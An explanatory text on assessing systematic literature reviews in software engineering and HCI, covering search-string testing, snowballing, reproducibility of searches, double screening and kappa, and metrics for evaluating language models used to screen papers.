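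Search terms are especially hard to choose in human–computer interaction, because researchers borrow their vocabulary from psychology, design and the social sciences. Tu, Nacke and Rogers (2025), in *Introducing the INSPIRE Framework*, point out that reviewers often print the final search string without explaining how they arrived at it. They interviewed eight librarians who help researchers with reviews and turned the advice into a framework for searching. A team first sets the review's goals, then identifies the databases that cover the subject. It collects terms widely before narrowing them down, and goes back to earlier steps when the results look wrong. The whole team takes part and records the changes. The framework is based on the librarians' experience, not on measurements of how many papers such searches find. The record of changes is probably its most useful requirement, because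 it shows readers which synonyms the team tried and dropped.

Reviewers also choose a starting year, and the topic should justify it. A review of language models that repair programs can start late and miss little, because the topic has a short history. Reviewers who search only the last five or ten years need a better reason than the round number.

The search date matters more in a fast-moving field. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using generative AI in literature reviews, came out in July 2026, but its searches date from 13 and 29 March 2025. They could not find research on generative AI published in the sixteen months in between. A reader who looks only at the publication date will think the evidence is more recent than it is.

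### Preprints and other unreviewed work

AI researchers often post a paper on the preprint server arXiv months before a conference or journal accepts it, and some never submit it to either. A review that covers only peer-reviewed work can be a year behind the field and is more exposed to publication bias.

A preprint may not have been peer reviewed, and a later version can have different numbers. The same study can also enter the review twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. The best compromise is usually to include preprints, label them, record which version the team read, and check whether the conclusions hold without them.

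A "multivocal" review combines research papers with grey literature, which is material from outside academic publishing, such as blog posts, company reports and talks. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) is a multivocal review of building software by telling an AI what one wants and largely accepting the code it writes. Much of what programmers know about this practice is in blogs. The reviewers count preprints separately from peer-reviewed papers, so readers can see how little the preprints add to the total. For the first of their two time windows, they included 33 peer-reviewed papers and four preprints. They also searched the databases twice, and only five publications appeared in both searches. Without the second search, they would have missed three of the 33 peer-reviewed papers and three of the four preprints.

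### Testing a search against known papers

A reviewer can measure a search by its sensitivity, the share of all relevant papers that it finds, and its precision, the share of its results that are relevant. Nobody knows how many relevant papers exist, so reviewers estimate sensitivity by checking how many papers the search finds from a set they already know to be relevant.

Suppose the team reviewing program-repair tools already knows 40 relevant papers before it searches. Its search string returns 1,500 records, including 30 of the 40. Sensitivity is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. The team screens all 1,500 records and finds 60 relevant papers, including those 30. Precision is 60 ÷ 1,500, or 4%, so the team reads 25 records for each paper it keeps.

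If the 40 papers are a fair sample of the relevant papers, the 60 the search found are about three quarters of the total, so there are about 80 relevant papers and the search missed about 20. This estimate is rough because 40 papers are a small sample. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between 60% and 86%, which would mean the search missed between about 10 and 40 papers.

A precision of 4% is ordinary. The database searches that Mourão and colleagues reconstructed had precisions between 1.7% and 4.4%. Reviewers generally accept the extra screening that low precision brings, because a search with low sensitivity would miss evidence. But Kuhrmann, Méndez Fernández and Daneva (2016), in *On the Pragmatic Design of Literature Studies in Software Engineering*, doubt that a team can deal seriously with tens of thousands of hits in an acceptable time. When they tried it, they needed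 about a year just to clean the data and select the papers.

Software engineers have a rule of thumb for when to stop revising a search string. Wohlin, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Successful Combination of Database Search and Snowballing for Identification of Primary Studies*, trace it to a 2011 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who accepted a string once it found at least 80% of the known papers. With a string that found 75%, the program-repair team would look at the ten known papers the string missed. Perhaps three aren't in any of the team's databases and seven use a phrase such as "automated debugging". Adding the phrase would recover the seven but also bring in many papers about other kinds of debugging.

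The test works only if the team found the 40 papers independently of the search string. Suppose it had collected them by typing "LLM program repair" into Google Scholar. The papers would all use the words in the string, which might then find 38 of them. The team would estimate a sensitivity of 95%, conclude that only three papers were missing, and stop, when about 20 were. A list of famous papers has a similar weakness, because later authors copy their vocabulary and almost any sensible string will find the famous papers.

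*Review on Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) explains the usual remedy, which software engineers call a quasi-gold standard. The reviewers pick a few relevant journals and conferences and a span of years, check every paper by hand, and use the relevant ones as the known set. The set still reflects the habits of those venues, so a search string that works well for software engineering conferences may work badly for machine learning ones.

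Many teams take shortcuts when they check their searches. *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems* (2026) gathered 151 candidates through a trial search in Google Scholar and the reference lists of earlier reviews, and chose 25 as its known set. The reviewers took the search terms from the titles, abstracts and keywords of those 25 papers, then used the same papers to validate the string. This is a sound way to find terms but a weak test, since the string was bound to suit the papers it came from. They could have kept back eight or ten of the papers for the final check. The *GUEST* team found all 13 papers it expected, which is reassuring, but 13 is a small number. Even if the papers were a random sample, a search that misses one relevant paper in five would find all 13 about once in 18 tries.

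### Snowballing

Reviewers can snowball backward, by checking the reference lists of the papers they have, or forward, by looking for later papers that cite them. Either way, they can find papers that use unexpected words or are in databases they didn't search.

Mourão and colleagues measured how much snowballing adds to database searches. Their three reviews, published in 2017, combined database searches with repeated rounds of backward and forward snowballing.

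| | Software process improvement | "Definition of done" in agile projects | Ontologies in process assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers selected before quality appraisal | 51 | 20 | 14 |
| Found by searching databases | 43% | 80% | 79% |
| Found after one round of snowballing | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Listed in Scopus | 82% | 95% | 50% |
| Returned by the string in Scopus | 14% | 35% | 21% |

The last two rows suggest that the wording of the search strings was a bigger problem than the database's coverage. Most of the papers on software process improvement were in Scopus, but the string found only one in six of those.

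These percentages probably overstate how much of the relevant literature the searches found. Mourão and colleagues counted a paper as relevant only if the original reviewers had selected it, so the percentages leave out relevant papers that both the databases and the snowballing missed. Three reviews about software processes are also a small base for advice to a whole field.

Snowballing can't replace the database search either. Mourão and colleagues snowballed from the first 60 results in Google Scholar and recovered 71%, 30% and 79% of the papers on three topics. The 30% is for the topic where they started with too few relevant papers. Snowballing follows a community's citation habits, so it can bring in many papers by the same authors and miss a group that nobody else cites. It can also miss very recent papers, which have few citations to follow.

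Wohlin and colleagues tested a combined approach by redoing a published review of how companies and universities collaborate in software engineering, having read its method but not its results. They searched Scopus, snowballed from every paper they included, and ended up with about 30% more studies than the original team, which had used several databases, some snowballing and a few selected venues. Some of the gain may come from how they selected papers rather than how they searched, because they let reviewers use "wild cards" to send a paper to full-text reading even if it failed a formal criterion.

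Most of the earlier comparisons that Wohlin and colleagues summarise found snowballing about as good as database searches, and in one of them, both methods led to much the same papers and conclusions. So a review without snowballing is not necessarily poor. But if it also reports no test of its search string, readers should assume it missed some papers, possibly many.

### Rerunning published searches

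Li (2021), in *Stop Building Castles on a Swamp!*, checked whether others could repeat the searches reported in software engineering reviews. Li found 11 tertiary studies through Google Scholar in May 2020 and collected the reviews they covered. Removing duplicates and reviews based only on manual searches left 311.

The check had three stages. A search string was reusable if the databases named in the paper still accepted it. A search was repeatable if Li could also apply the same fields and time period. It was reproducible if the number of results was then within a factor of ten of the number in the paper. Of the 311 reviews, 133 (43%) had a reusable string, 39 (13%) had a repeatable search, and 15 (5%) had a reproducible one.

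A factor of ten is a generous margin, since a review that reported 200 results would pass if the repeated search returned 25 or 1,900. Most of the failures happened before Li could compare any numbers, and many came from information missing from the papers.

| Problem | Reviews |
|---|---|
| No search string in the paper | 6 |
| String in a report or online attachment that had disappeared | 5 |
| Rules for combining the terms, but not all the terms | 4 |
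| Terms, but no rules for combining them | 17 |
| So many possible combinations that nobody could tell which the reviewers had used | 10 |
| No databases named | 6 |
| Search fields or time period missing | 204 |
| No separate number of results for each database | 120 |
| Different databases named in different parts of the paper | 5 |

In one of the ten reviews with too many combinations, the reviewers paired each of 29 terms with one or more terms from a list of 44.

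The first five problems account for only about 40 of the 178 strings that Li couldn't reuse. Typing errors and database limits explain others, but the paper doesn't give a number for either. So it is hard to tell how many of the failures were the reviewers' fault.

Search engines and digital libraries limit the search strings they accept. When Li wrote, Google Scholar accepted no more than 256 characters, and IEEE Xplore no more than six wildcards (symbols that stand for any ending of a word). ScienceDirect accepted no wildcards, no more than 500 characters and no more than eight operators in each field. Li thought ScienceDirect had become stricter, so that strings that once worked no longer did. The ACM library had started to accept long strings but had removed one of its search fields. These limits change, so a reviewer today should look up the current ones.

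Databases can also fail without warning the user. IEEE Xplore returned "No results found" if the text for a particular field began with an opening bracket, regardless of which papers it held. Many search engines don't check for mistakes such as unpaired brackets, and run a different search from the one the reviewer intended.

One review reported that a search of titles and abstracts in IEEE Xplore found 234 papers published up to 2014. The search string was easy to reuse, but Li got only one result from titles, nine from abstracts, and 21 from all metadata fields. Li couldn't tell whether the reviewers had misreported the search or the database had changed.

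Nine teams had linked to outside documents for their search strings, settings or results, but only one of those documents was still available. One team had built a website so that others could repeat its study, but only the home page was left.

Li's result, like a low score for reporting, shows that readers can seldom verify the work, but it doesn't mean the work was bad. A team whose search string is lost may still have found every important paper, especially if it also snowballed. Li compared only the number of results, so even the 15 successes may have returned different papers. The problem is clearest when somebody wants to update a review, because without the string they have to start again.

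Medicine has stricter customs. *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026) describes publishing the query as a requirement for medical systematic reviews. But *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* (Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues, 2023) found that 23 of 100 reviews, randomly sampled from those the medical database MEDLINE indexed in November 2021, gave no search strategy.

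The 100 reviews contained 453 database searches. Rethlefsen and colleagues checked how fully each search was reported, using six items from *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), a reporting guideline for searches. The items are the name of the database and its platform, whether the reviewers searched several databases at once, the full strategy, any limits, the date, and the number of records. Only 22 searches (4.9%) met all six. The team also tested whether the searches could be reproduced by rerunning them, and came within 10% of the original number of results for 47 (10.4%). Sixteen searches (3.5%) passed both tests, and only one of the 100 reviews had every search pass both.

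These results don't show that medicine is worse than software engineering. Li allowed the numbers to differ by a factor of ten, while Rethlefsen and colleagues allowed 10%. Rethlefsen and colleagues could compare numbers for 88 searches, and most of those would have passed a test as loose as Li's. The medical searches were also recent, and some of the people who reran them were librarians, who could use their expertise to fill gaps. In both fields, the information is usually missing.

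In the medical study, most of the 47 searches that came within 10% were in supplementary files attached to the article, which seem to last better than the private websites in Li's sample. Only four of the 47 used one general string for several databases, so it helps to print the exact string for each database. The study also confirms that a repeatable search is not necessarily a good one. Ten of the 16 searches that passed both tests contained errors, which a faithful rerun would repeat.

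More recent evidence from computing is indirect. Achkar and colleagues started from 1,339 open-access, peer-reviewed papers with "systematic review" in the title, and 1,212 of them (91%) stated their search string. That is encouraging, but the sample excludes reviews without that phrase in the title, and nobody reran the strings in the original databases.

### Search strings written by language models

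Reviewers now also use language models to write their search strings. Most tests of this use medical topics, where specialists have already built good strings for comparison. The tests themselves have been hard to reproduce.

In 2023 a team tried ChatGPT on a standard collection of medical review topics, and the search strings from its best prompt found 50% of the relevant papers. In *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024), other researchers used the same prompts with newer models and found no more than 15% of the relevant papers in that collection. Wang, Scells and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2023 study, ran the prompts again for *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) and found 51% with a version of GPT-3.5. Search strings that specialists had written found 84%.

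Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a step that the 2024 team skipped. Models sometimes write search strings with broken syntax, which return nothing. The 2023 team discarded these strings and asked the models again, while the 2024 team counted them. The 2024 team also forced the models to answer in a fixed data format, which can make the answers worse. The results therefore depend a lot on details that people writing a review might not think to report.

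The strongest model in the 2025 test, OpenAI's o1, reached 65% with one prompt. The models' search strings were also narrower. Specialists' strings returned nearly 50 records for each relevant paper, compared with about nine for GPT-3.5's most sensitive prompt. The shorter list is partly the result of missing relevant papers, though reviewers may find it attractive.

Averages also hide complete failures, so a reviewer who tries a model on one topic could find every relevant paper or none. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested a model that built search strings in several steps for 81 medical reviews, leaving out reviews with very large searches. The strings found 62% of the target papers on average, but 35 of them found every one and 18 found none. In a later run, 62 strings found every target paper and three found none.

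In the only large test on computing topics, Achkar and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the title and objective of each review in their test. Its search strings found only 10% of the works the reviews cite, compared with 34% for simplified versions of the reviewers' own strings. That model is old, and current ones probably write better strings. Reviewers can check a generated string like any other, by testing it against papers found independently. They should publish the string as well as the prompt, because the same prompt may produce a different string next time.

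## Checking the selection of studies

A search usually returns hundreds or thousands of records, most of them irrelevant, and the reviewers have to decide which to keep. Any relevant papers they wrongly reject add to those the search missed. If a search finds 75% of the relevant papers and the reviewers wrongly reject a tenth of those, the review covers about 68% of the relevant literature.

### Inclusion criteria

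Inclusion criteria are the conditions a paper must meet to enter a review, and exclusion criteria are reasons to leave it out. The team reviewing program-repair tools might include papers that test a language model on real bugs and exclude papers shorter than six pages.

Two people who apply the same selection criteria to the same papers often find that the criteria are less clear than they looked. In *Enhancement of the Study Selection Process using Cohen's Kappa Statistic*, Pérez, Díaz and colleagues (2020) tested their criteria on batches of 15 papers. In the first batch, one researcher accepted a master's thesis and the other rejected it, because no criterion covered theses. The two also disagreed about what counted as a "well-defined description" of how studies were selected, and gave different reasons for rejecting four papers. The team rewrote the criteria, but the researchers disagreed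 about the same phrase in the next batch, so the team relaxed that requirement.

Abstracts leave out a lot, so at the title-and-abstract stage reviewers commonly keep a paper if the two screeners can't agree on it. At the full-text stage, the screeners settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person to decide.

Readers can check the full-text decisions if the authors list the papers they rejected and why. A specialist who notices a familiar paper missing can then look up the reason. *Sentiment Analysis in Digital Spaces* (Äyräväinen, Hinds and Davidson, 2023), an audit of 38 reviews on sentiment analysis (the automatic detection of opinions and emotions in text), provides such a list.

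### Double screening and kappa

When two people screen the same records separately, each can catch the other's slips, and their disagreements show which criteria are unclear. Suppose two screeners each go through 1,000 records:

| | B includes | B excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A includes | 40 | 30 |
| A excludes | 30 | 900 |

They agree on 940 records, or 94%. But each includes only 70 records (7%), so they would agree on most records even if they chose at random. By chance, both would include a record 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5% of the time, and both would exclude it 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of the time, which makes 87% in total. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

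kappa = (0.94 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) = 0.54

On the scale most reviewers use, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 mean "moderate" agreement. Even that label is generous here, because the two screeners disagree about 60 of the 100 records that at least one of them wanted to include. The 94% agreement comes mostly from the 900 records that were easy to reject.

Suppose the two screeners discuss the 60 disputed records and keep 30 of them, 15 from each screener. With the 40 records both had already chosen, the final list has 70. Either screener working alone would have missed 15 of these, or about a fifth. There will also be some relevant records that both missed. If their mistakes are unrelated, there are about 15 × 15 ÷ 40, or six, such records. The number is probably higher, because a vague abstract tends to mislead both screeners.

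Kappa also depends on how many of the records are relevant. If the screeners had each included half of the 1,000 records and still agreed on 94%, kappa would be 0.88. In an earlier review by two members of Pérez's team, the researchers agreed on eight of ten papers, but kappa was only 0.375 because seven of those eight were rejections. Pérez and colleagues therefore think reviewers should also report the plain percentage. Printing all four counts, as in the table above, is even better because readers can calculate the other figures from them.

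### Screening only a sample twice

Double screening roughly doubles the work, so many teams do it only for a sample. In *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026), a mapping study, two reviewers both screened a random sample of about 10% of the papers at each stage, and their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from moderate to substantial. In *Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2022), a review of reviews, two researchers compared their decisions on 15 papers, settled their differences, and then screened the other 1,552 individually.

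Pérez and colleagues proposed a procedure for checking that two people select studies consistently. Both screen the same 15 papers, calculate their agreement (kappa), and discuss the disagreements. They repeat this with new papers until kappa is above 0.8, then divide the remaining papers between them. In a trial on 152 software engineering reviews, kappa was 0.70 in the first round, 0.74 in the second, and 1 in the third. Having only one person screen each of the other 107 reduced the total time by 28% compared with both people screening everything. With a very large number of papers, the time saved would approach 50%.

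The procedure is a good way to improve the criteria, but 15 papers are too few to show that two people can safely work alone. Two people who disagree on one paper in ten will agree on all 15 about one time in five. The trial was also unusually easy, because about two thirds of the papers were relevant. If only 4% of the records are relevant, as in a typical database search, more than half of random batches of 15 will contain no relevant papers. If both screeners reject the whole batch, kappa can't be calculated. At that rate, a sample would need about 500 records to include about 20 relevant papers.

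Kappa also depends on which records are included in the calculation. Äyräväinen and colleagues had their first author screen all 210 records, and the other two rechecked 82. Half of the 82 were records the first author had marked "maybe", which the team used to discuss the criteria. They calculated kappa on the other half and got 0.72 and 0.60. Leaving out the doubtful records probably made the agreement look better than it was.

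A safeguard that takes less work is to have a second person check every rejection. *A Quality Assessment Instrument for Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2021) requires this of teams that don't have two people screen everything, because a paper accepted by mistake is checked again at the full-text stage, but nobody looks again at one rejected by mistake. Pérez and colleagues point out that the second person may be influenced by knowing that a colleague has already rejected the paper. Mixing in some accepted papers, without marking which is which, would reduce this problem.

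### What reviews report about screening

Three items of the PRISMA 2020 checklist, which is reproduced in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on misinformation, cover the selection of studies. Authors should state their inclusion and exclusion criteria and how they grouped the studies for synthesis. They should report how many people screened each record and each full text, whether they worked independently, and any automation tools used. They should also report the numbers from the first search results to the final set of studies, ideally in a flow diagram.

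Most reviews in the audits fall short on the second of these items. Of the 38 sentiment-analysis reviews, most of them published from 2020 to 2022, nine clearly described how the authors had checked their screening, five described it in part, and 24 didn't mention any check. Two reported a measure of agreement. All 38 stated their inclusion criteria, but only because Äyräväinen and colleagues excluded reviews that didn't.

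Pérez and colleagues found that 12 of 100 software engineering reviews from 2005 to 2018 mentioned kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. Similarly, Stefanidi and colleagues found that 13% of reviews in human–computer interaction reported inter-rater reliability. Pérez and colleagues sampled only reviews that described their selection process, so the share across software engineering was probably lower than 12%.

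Reviewers may check their selection of studies more often than they report. Pérez and colleagues cite Zhang and Ali Babar, who surveyed 52 people and concluded that about 80% of systematic reviewers have two people select the studies. However, people who answer such surveys may be more careful than average.

A missing kappa matters less if two people screened every record and resolved every disagreement before making the final list. It matters more if one person screened most of the records alone, because agreement on a sample is then the only evidence that the decisions were consistent. If the authors don't say who screened the records, it is safest to assume that one person did.

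### Why accuracy misleads

Software has helped reviewers screen papers for years. Bolaños, Salatino and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Literature Reviews*, examined 21 AI tools for systematic reviews, and 19 could help with screening. Typically, reviewers label some papers, the tool learns from the labels and suggests more, and the reviewers correct its suggestions. A language model can start without labels, because reviewers can give it the criteria and an abstract and ask whether to include the paper.

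Researchers usually test a model that screens studies by comparing its decisions with those of the people who did the original review. Accuracy, the share of decisions that match, is a bad measure. If 50 of 1,000 records are relevant, a tool that rejects everything is 95% accurate but finds none of the relevant records.

Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed a study by Delgado-Chaves and colleagues that tested 18 language models on screening records for three health reviews. In one review, a small model, Gemma 7B, rejected all 4,496 records, including the 172 relevant ones, but was 96% accurate. Two models that found some of the relevant papers had lower accuracy. Across the three reviews, the models missed more than half of the relevant papers in 46 of 54 tests.

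Four counts fully describe a screener's decisions: relevant papers kept, relevant papers missed, irrelevant papers kept and irrelevant papers rejected. The share of relevant papers that the screener missed is called "lost evidence" and equals 1 minus sensitivity.

Madeyski and colleagues also recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for guessing:

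MCC = (relevant kept × irrelevant rejected − surplus kept × relevant missed) ÷ √(all kept × all relevant × all irrelevant × all rejected)

A tool can't get a high MCC by rejecting every paper. But MCC treats missing a relevant paper and including an irrelevant one as equally bad. Missing a relevant paper is worse, because it may never be found again, while an irrelevant one only takes somebody a few minutes at the next stage. Madeyski and colleagues therefore propose a weighted version in which each relevant paper counts as ten.

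The choice of measure can change which model looks best. SESR-Eval is a benchmark with nine models and 24 software engineering reviews. These are the results for one of its larger reviews, which had 515 relevant papers among 9,695:

| Model | Relevant papers kept | Surplus papers kept | Accuracy | Lost evidence | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 213 | 94.4% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
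| GPT-4.1 mini | 289 | 331 | 94.3% | 43.9% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 485 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 5.8% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 505 | 7,598 | 21.5% | 1.9% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Ministral 8B | 515 | 9,180 | 5.3% | 0% | undefined | undefined |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy but missed nearly two thirds of the relevant papers. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) but missed 44% of them. GPT-4o had the highest weighted MCC, but it kept 2,228 papers, so people would have to read 23% of the records and would still miss 30 relevant papers. Sensitivity alone doesn't show which model is useful either. Ministral 8B found every relevant paper by keeping everything, and GPT-4.1 nano kept more than 8,000 papers.

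For GPT-4o, the weighting turns 485 relevant papers kept into 4,850 and 30 missed into 300:

(4,850 × 7,437 − 1,743 × 300) ÷ √(6,593 × 5,150 × 9,180 × 7,737) = 0.72

MCC and its weighted version chose different models in 12 of the 22 reviews where both could be calculated.

Madeyski and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent reason for choosing a weight of ten, but they did check other weights. The choice changed at a weight below seven in all 12 reviews, and at about 2.7 or less in half of them. The result therefore doesn't depend on using exactly ten, though this doesn't show that ten is right. Other researchers have used 30, or required a sensitivity of 95%.

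The weighted MCC counts correct rejections as well as mistakes, so it can differ between two settings whose weighted mistakes add up to nearly the same total. In one test of ChatGPT, a strict setting missed 16 relevant papers and kept 17 surplus ones, while a lenient setting missed 14 and kept 35. If each missed paper counts as ten surplus ones, the totals are 177 and 175, but the weighted MCC is 0.33 for the strict setting and 0.20 for the lenient one. For a reader who cares mostly about missed papers, lost evidence is the better measure to look at first.

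### Recommendations for testing a screener

*LLM4SCREENLIT* draws its recommendations from 29 papers that tested language models as screeners. Madeyski and colleagues took most of the papers from two earlier reviews and found the rest through informal searches. One person extracted the data. For these reasons, the counts below are only a rough guide to the field.

| Recommendation | Practice in the 29 papers |
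|---|---|
| Report lost evidence, MCC and weighted MCC, and don't rely on accuracy | 17 reported accuracy and three reported MCC |
| Publish the four counts for every model, prompt and review | Seven did |
| State and justify how much worse a missed paper is than a surplus one | Ten considered the difference, but none of the five that claimed to save work counted the cost of missed papers |
| Report how often the model gave no usable answer, and pass those papers to a person | Three reported how often this happened |
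| Avoid testing a model on reviews it may have seen in training | Nine tested models on new reviews; one used older data but made sure it was published after the model's release |

Reviewers who want to use a model to screen studies should first decide what share of the relevant studies they can accept losing, which may be larger for a mapping study than for a systematic review. They should then test the model on a random sample that people have also screened and report how uncertain the result is. If the model loses too many relevant studies and a better prompt doesn't help, they should go back to human screening. Madeyski and colleagues suggest, as an example, requiring a lower confidence limit for sensitivity above 80%.

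Showing that a model meets the 80% requirement for finding relevant papers takes a large sample. If 5% of the records are relevant, a sample of 300 contains about 15 relevant papers. A model that misses 18% of relevant papers would still find all 15 about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on 300 records only just meets the requirement.

The published figures for how many relevant papers a model misses are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, many of the papers that people keep after reading the abstracts turn out to be irrelevant when they read the full text. In the test of ChatGPT, the stricter setting missed 16 papers in one review and 35 in another, but only two and four of these, respectively, were kept after the full-text stage. Second, nobody knows how many relevant papers two careful people miss. Madeyski and colleagues call for studies that measure this, since a model has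 to match that standard.

Most of the tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. Some older results were already good. Thode and colleagues combined two models and found 98–99% of the relevant papers in software engineering reviews, and about a quarter of the papers the models kept were relevant. But the reviews may have been in the models' training data. Thode and colleagues acknowledged this risk but did nothing to reduce it.

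### How much a missed study matters

Some papers affect a review's result far more than others, so giving every missed paper the same weight is a simplification. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented meta-analysis of five studies, one of which carries 63% of the weight. The pooled result hardly changes if reviewers miss the other four, but it points the other way if they find only the smallest study.

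They then removed papers at random from 32 Cochrane reviews, which together report 824 pooled results, and averaged the outcomes over 20 runs. With one paper missing from each review, 4.6% of the results changed. With five missing, average sensitivity fell to 63% and 24% of the results changed. Of these roughly 200 changed results, 80 had no studies left to pool, because half of the original results depended on only one or two studies.

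"Changed" includes tiny numerical differences, so fewer of the reviews' conclusions would have changed. Kusa and colleagues cite a comparison by Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, who repeated the searches of 60 Cochrane reviews in shortened forms. Searching two databases, or one database and reference lists, led to the opposite conclusion in only 2% of cases.

Missing papers is still risky despite these findings. Kusa and colleagues removed papers at random, but screeners and models probably don't miss them at random. They are more likely to reject papers with unusual vocabulary or thin abstracts, and those papers may have different results. The studies also cover only medical reviews of treatments. One missing paper matters little in a mapping study of 300 papers, where it changes a count by one, but it can change the answer of a review that depends on a few studies, as is common in computing.

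### Disclosing the use of AI

Reviewers who use a language model to screen papers should report the model and version, the prompt, what share of its decisions people checked, and how many relevant papers it missed in a test. PRISMA 2020 already covers automation tools used in selection, but in little detail. Two recent proposals add more detail.

*Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst, Moenck and colleagues, 2025) adapts guidelines for AI in medical research into a PRISMA extension called PRISMA-trAIce. The paper gives the number of items as 14, but its table lists 17. Under PRISMA-trAIce, review authors should report which tools they used at each stage, the full prompts and settings, how many people checked the output, and whether those checkers worked independently. The flow diagram has separate boxes for papers that people excluded and papers that AI excluded,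 so a reader can see how much of the selection depended on the tool.

*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) bases its proposal on 888 papers about automating reviews, published up to June 2025. About 62% came from the life sciences and medicine and 16% from engineering and technology. Among papers from 2023 onwards, 38% of those that used a software product reported no evaluation of it, compared with 9% of those that used a language model. Authors who used a product as an aid may have had less reason to test it than authors studying the method. The product may also have been tested elsewhere, but a reader of the review still has no evidence that it worked.

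Of 118 papers that were entirely positive about language models, 52% also reported that the model wasn't yet reliable or accurate enough for its intended job.

The PRISMA-LLM checklist has 16 items. For screening, authors should report the decision rules, who checked the model's decisions and what proportion they checked, how many records people and AI each processed, and the numbers of missed and surplus papers. Zabaleta and Lin also define five levels of technical detail, from off-the-shelf software to teams of AI agents. They warn against reading these levels as levels of risk, because they describe only how complicated the system is. A simple product that excludes papers without human checks needs stronger testing than an elaborate system that only drafts text for the authors to correct.

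Neither proposal is an official PRISMA guideline, and neither has gone through a formal consensus process or been tested with users. Holst and colleagues plan to revise theirs every year using comments from researchers. For now, either is mainly useful to readers as a list of questions to ask about any review that used AI.

It is still unknown whether AI-assisted reviews are better or worse than others. Jay, Morgan and colleagues (2026) have registered a study to find out, in *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*. They will match each AI-assisted health review from 2023 to 2025 with two reviews that report no AI use, on similar topics and from about the same time. Two people will score every review with AMSTAR 2 and PRISMA 2020. The team will also rerun some of the review tasks to see whether a model gives the same answers twice, and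 score how fully the AI-assisted reviews disclose what they used. They plan to finish the analysis by April 2027 and publish in mid-2027.

Poor disclosure will also affect this study, because Jay and colleagues can identify AI-assisted reviews only if the authors reported using AI. The comparison group may therefore include some reviews with undisclosed AI use, which would probably make the two groups look more alike than they are.

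## Checking how the included studies were appraised

After selecting studies, reviewers need to appraise the quality of each one to judge how far to trust it. If they skip this step, a careless experiment counts as much as a careful one.

Suppose the team reviewing program-repair tools ends up with six studies. In four of them, researchers tested a language model on a well-known set of bugs whose fixes had been online for years, and it repaired about 60%. In the other two, they used bugs discovered after the model's training had ended, and it repaired about 25%. The plain average of the six is 48%, which is misleading because nobody can tell whether the model in the first four studies repaired the bugs or remembered the fixes. If the team excludes those four studies, the figure is 25%. If it counts each of them as a quarter of a study, the figure is 37%, though a quarter is an arbitrary choice.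 The most useful option here is probably to report the two groups separately and explain the gap.

### Why reviewers appraise studies

Software engineers mostly use appraisal to decide which studies to include. Yang and colleagues, whose results Kitchenham and colleagues summarise, examined 241 systematic reviews from 2004 to 2018 whose authors had used an appraisal instrument. In 46 of the reviews the authors didn't say why they had used it. The authors of the other 195 gave 202 reasons:

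| Reason for appraising studies | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| To extend the inclusion and exclusion criteria | 54% |
| To interpret the findings and judge how strong the conclusions can be | 16% |
| To learn about the state of research on the topic | 14% |
| To make sure that only good studies get in | 10% |
| To weight studies in the synthesis | 5% |

Nearly two thirds of the 202 reasons concern which papers to include, and only about ten concern weighting. Excluding weak studies is legitimate, but a team that uses its scores only for that treats a study that barely passed like the best one in the set. A reader should therefore check whether the scores appear again in the review's findings.

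The sample contains only reviews with an appraisal, so it doesn't show how many teams skip the step. Most teams in human–computer interaction seem to skip it, since only three of the 41 CHI reviews reported any appraisal. In software engineering, Yang and colleagues found that the instruments were more varied and more rigorous than in their earlier study, which ended in 2013.

A mapping study can reasonably skip appraising the quality of its included studies, as SEGRESS allows, because even a badly designed study of program repair belongs in a count of studies on that topic. The exemption no longer applies if the mapping study concludes that one technique works better than another, or recommends a tool because many papers report good results with it.

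The mix of study designs in computing still makes appraisal difficult. According to *GUEST*, software engineers haven't agreed on instruments for judging risk of bias. Many review teams write their own appraisal questions, so readers have to look at the questions as well as the scores.

### When the questions only test relevance

Home-made appraisal questions often test whether a paper is on topic instead of whether its results are trustworthy. Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*, reviewed 50 studies of language models that refactor code, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. They scored each study on three questions, with 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "partially" and 0 for "no":

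1. Does the study focus explicitly on refactoring with language models?
2. Does it include an automatic or semi-automatic way of doing so?
3. Does it sufficiently describe the technique, the algorithm and the evaluation?

The first two questions concern the topic. The team's inclusion criteria already required papers to discuss refactoring with language models and ruled out papers whose main contribution was something else, so almost any included paper would earn those two points. The third question is about reporting quality. No question covers whether the researchers tested the model fairly, so a study that tested a model on code from its training data could still score three out of three if it described the test clearly.

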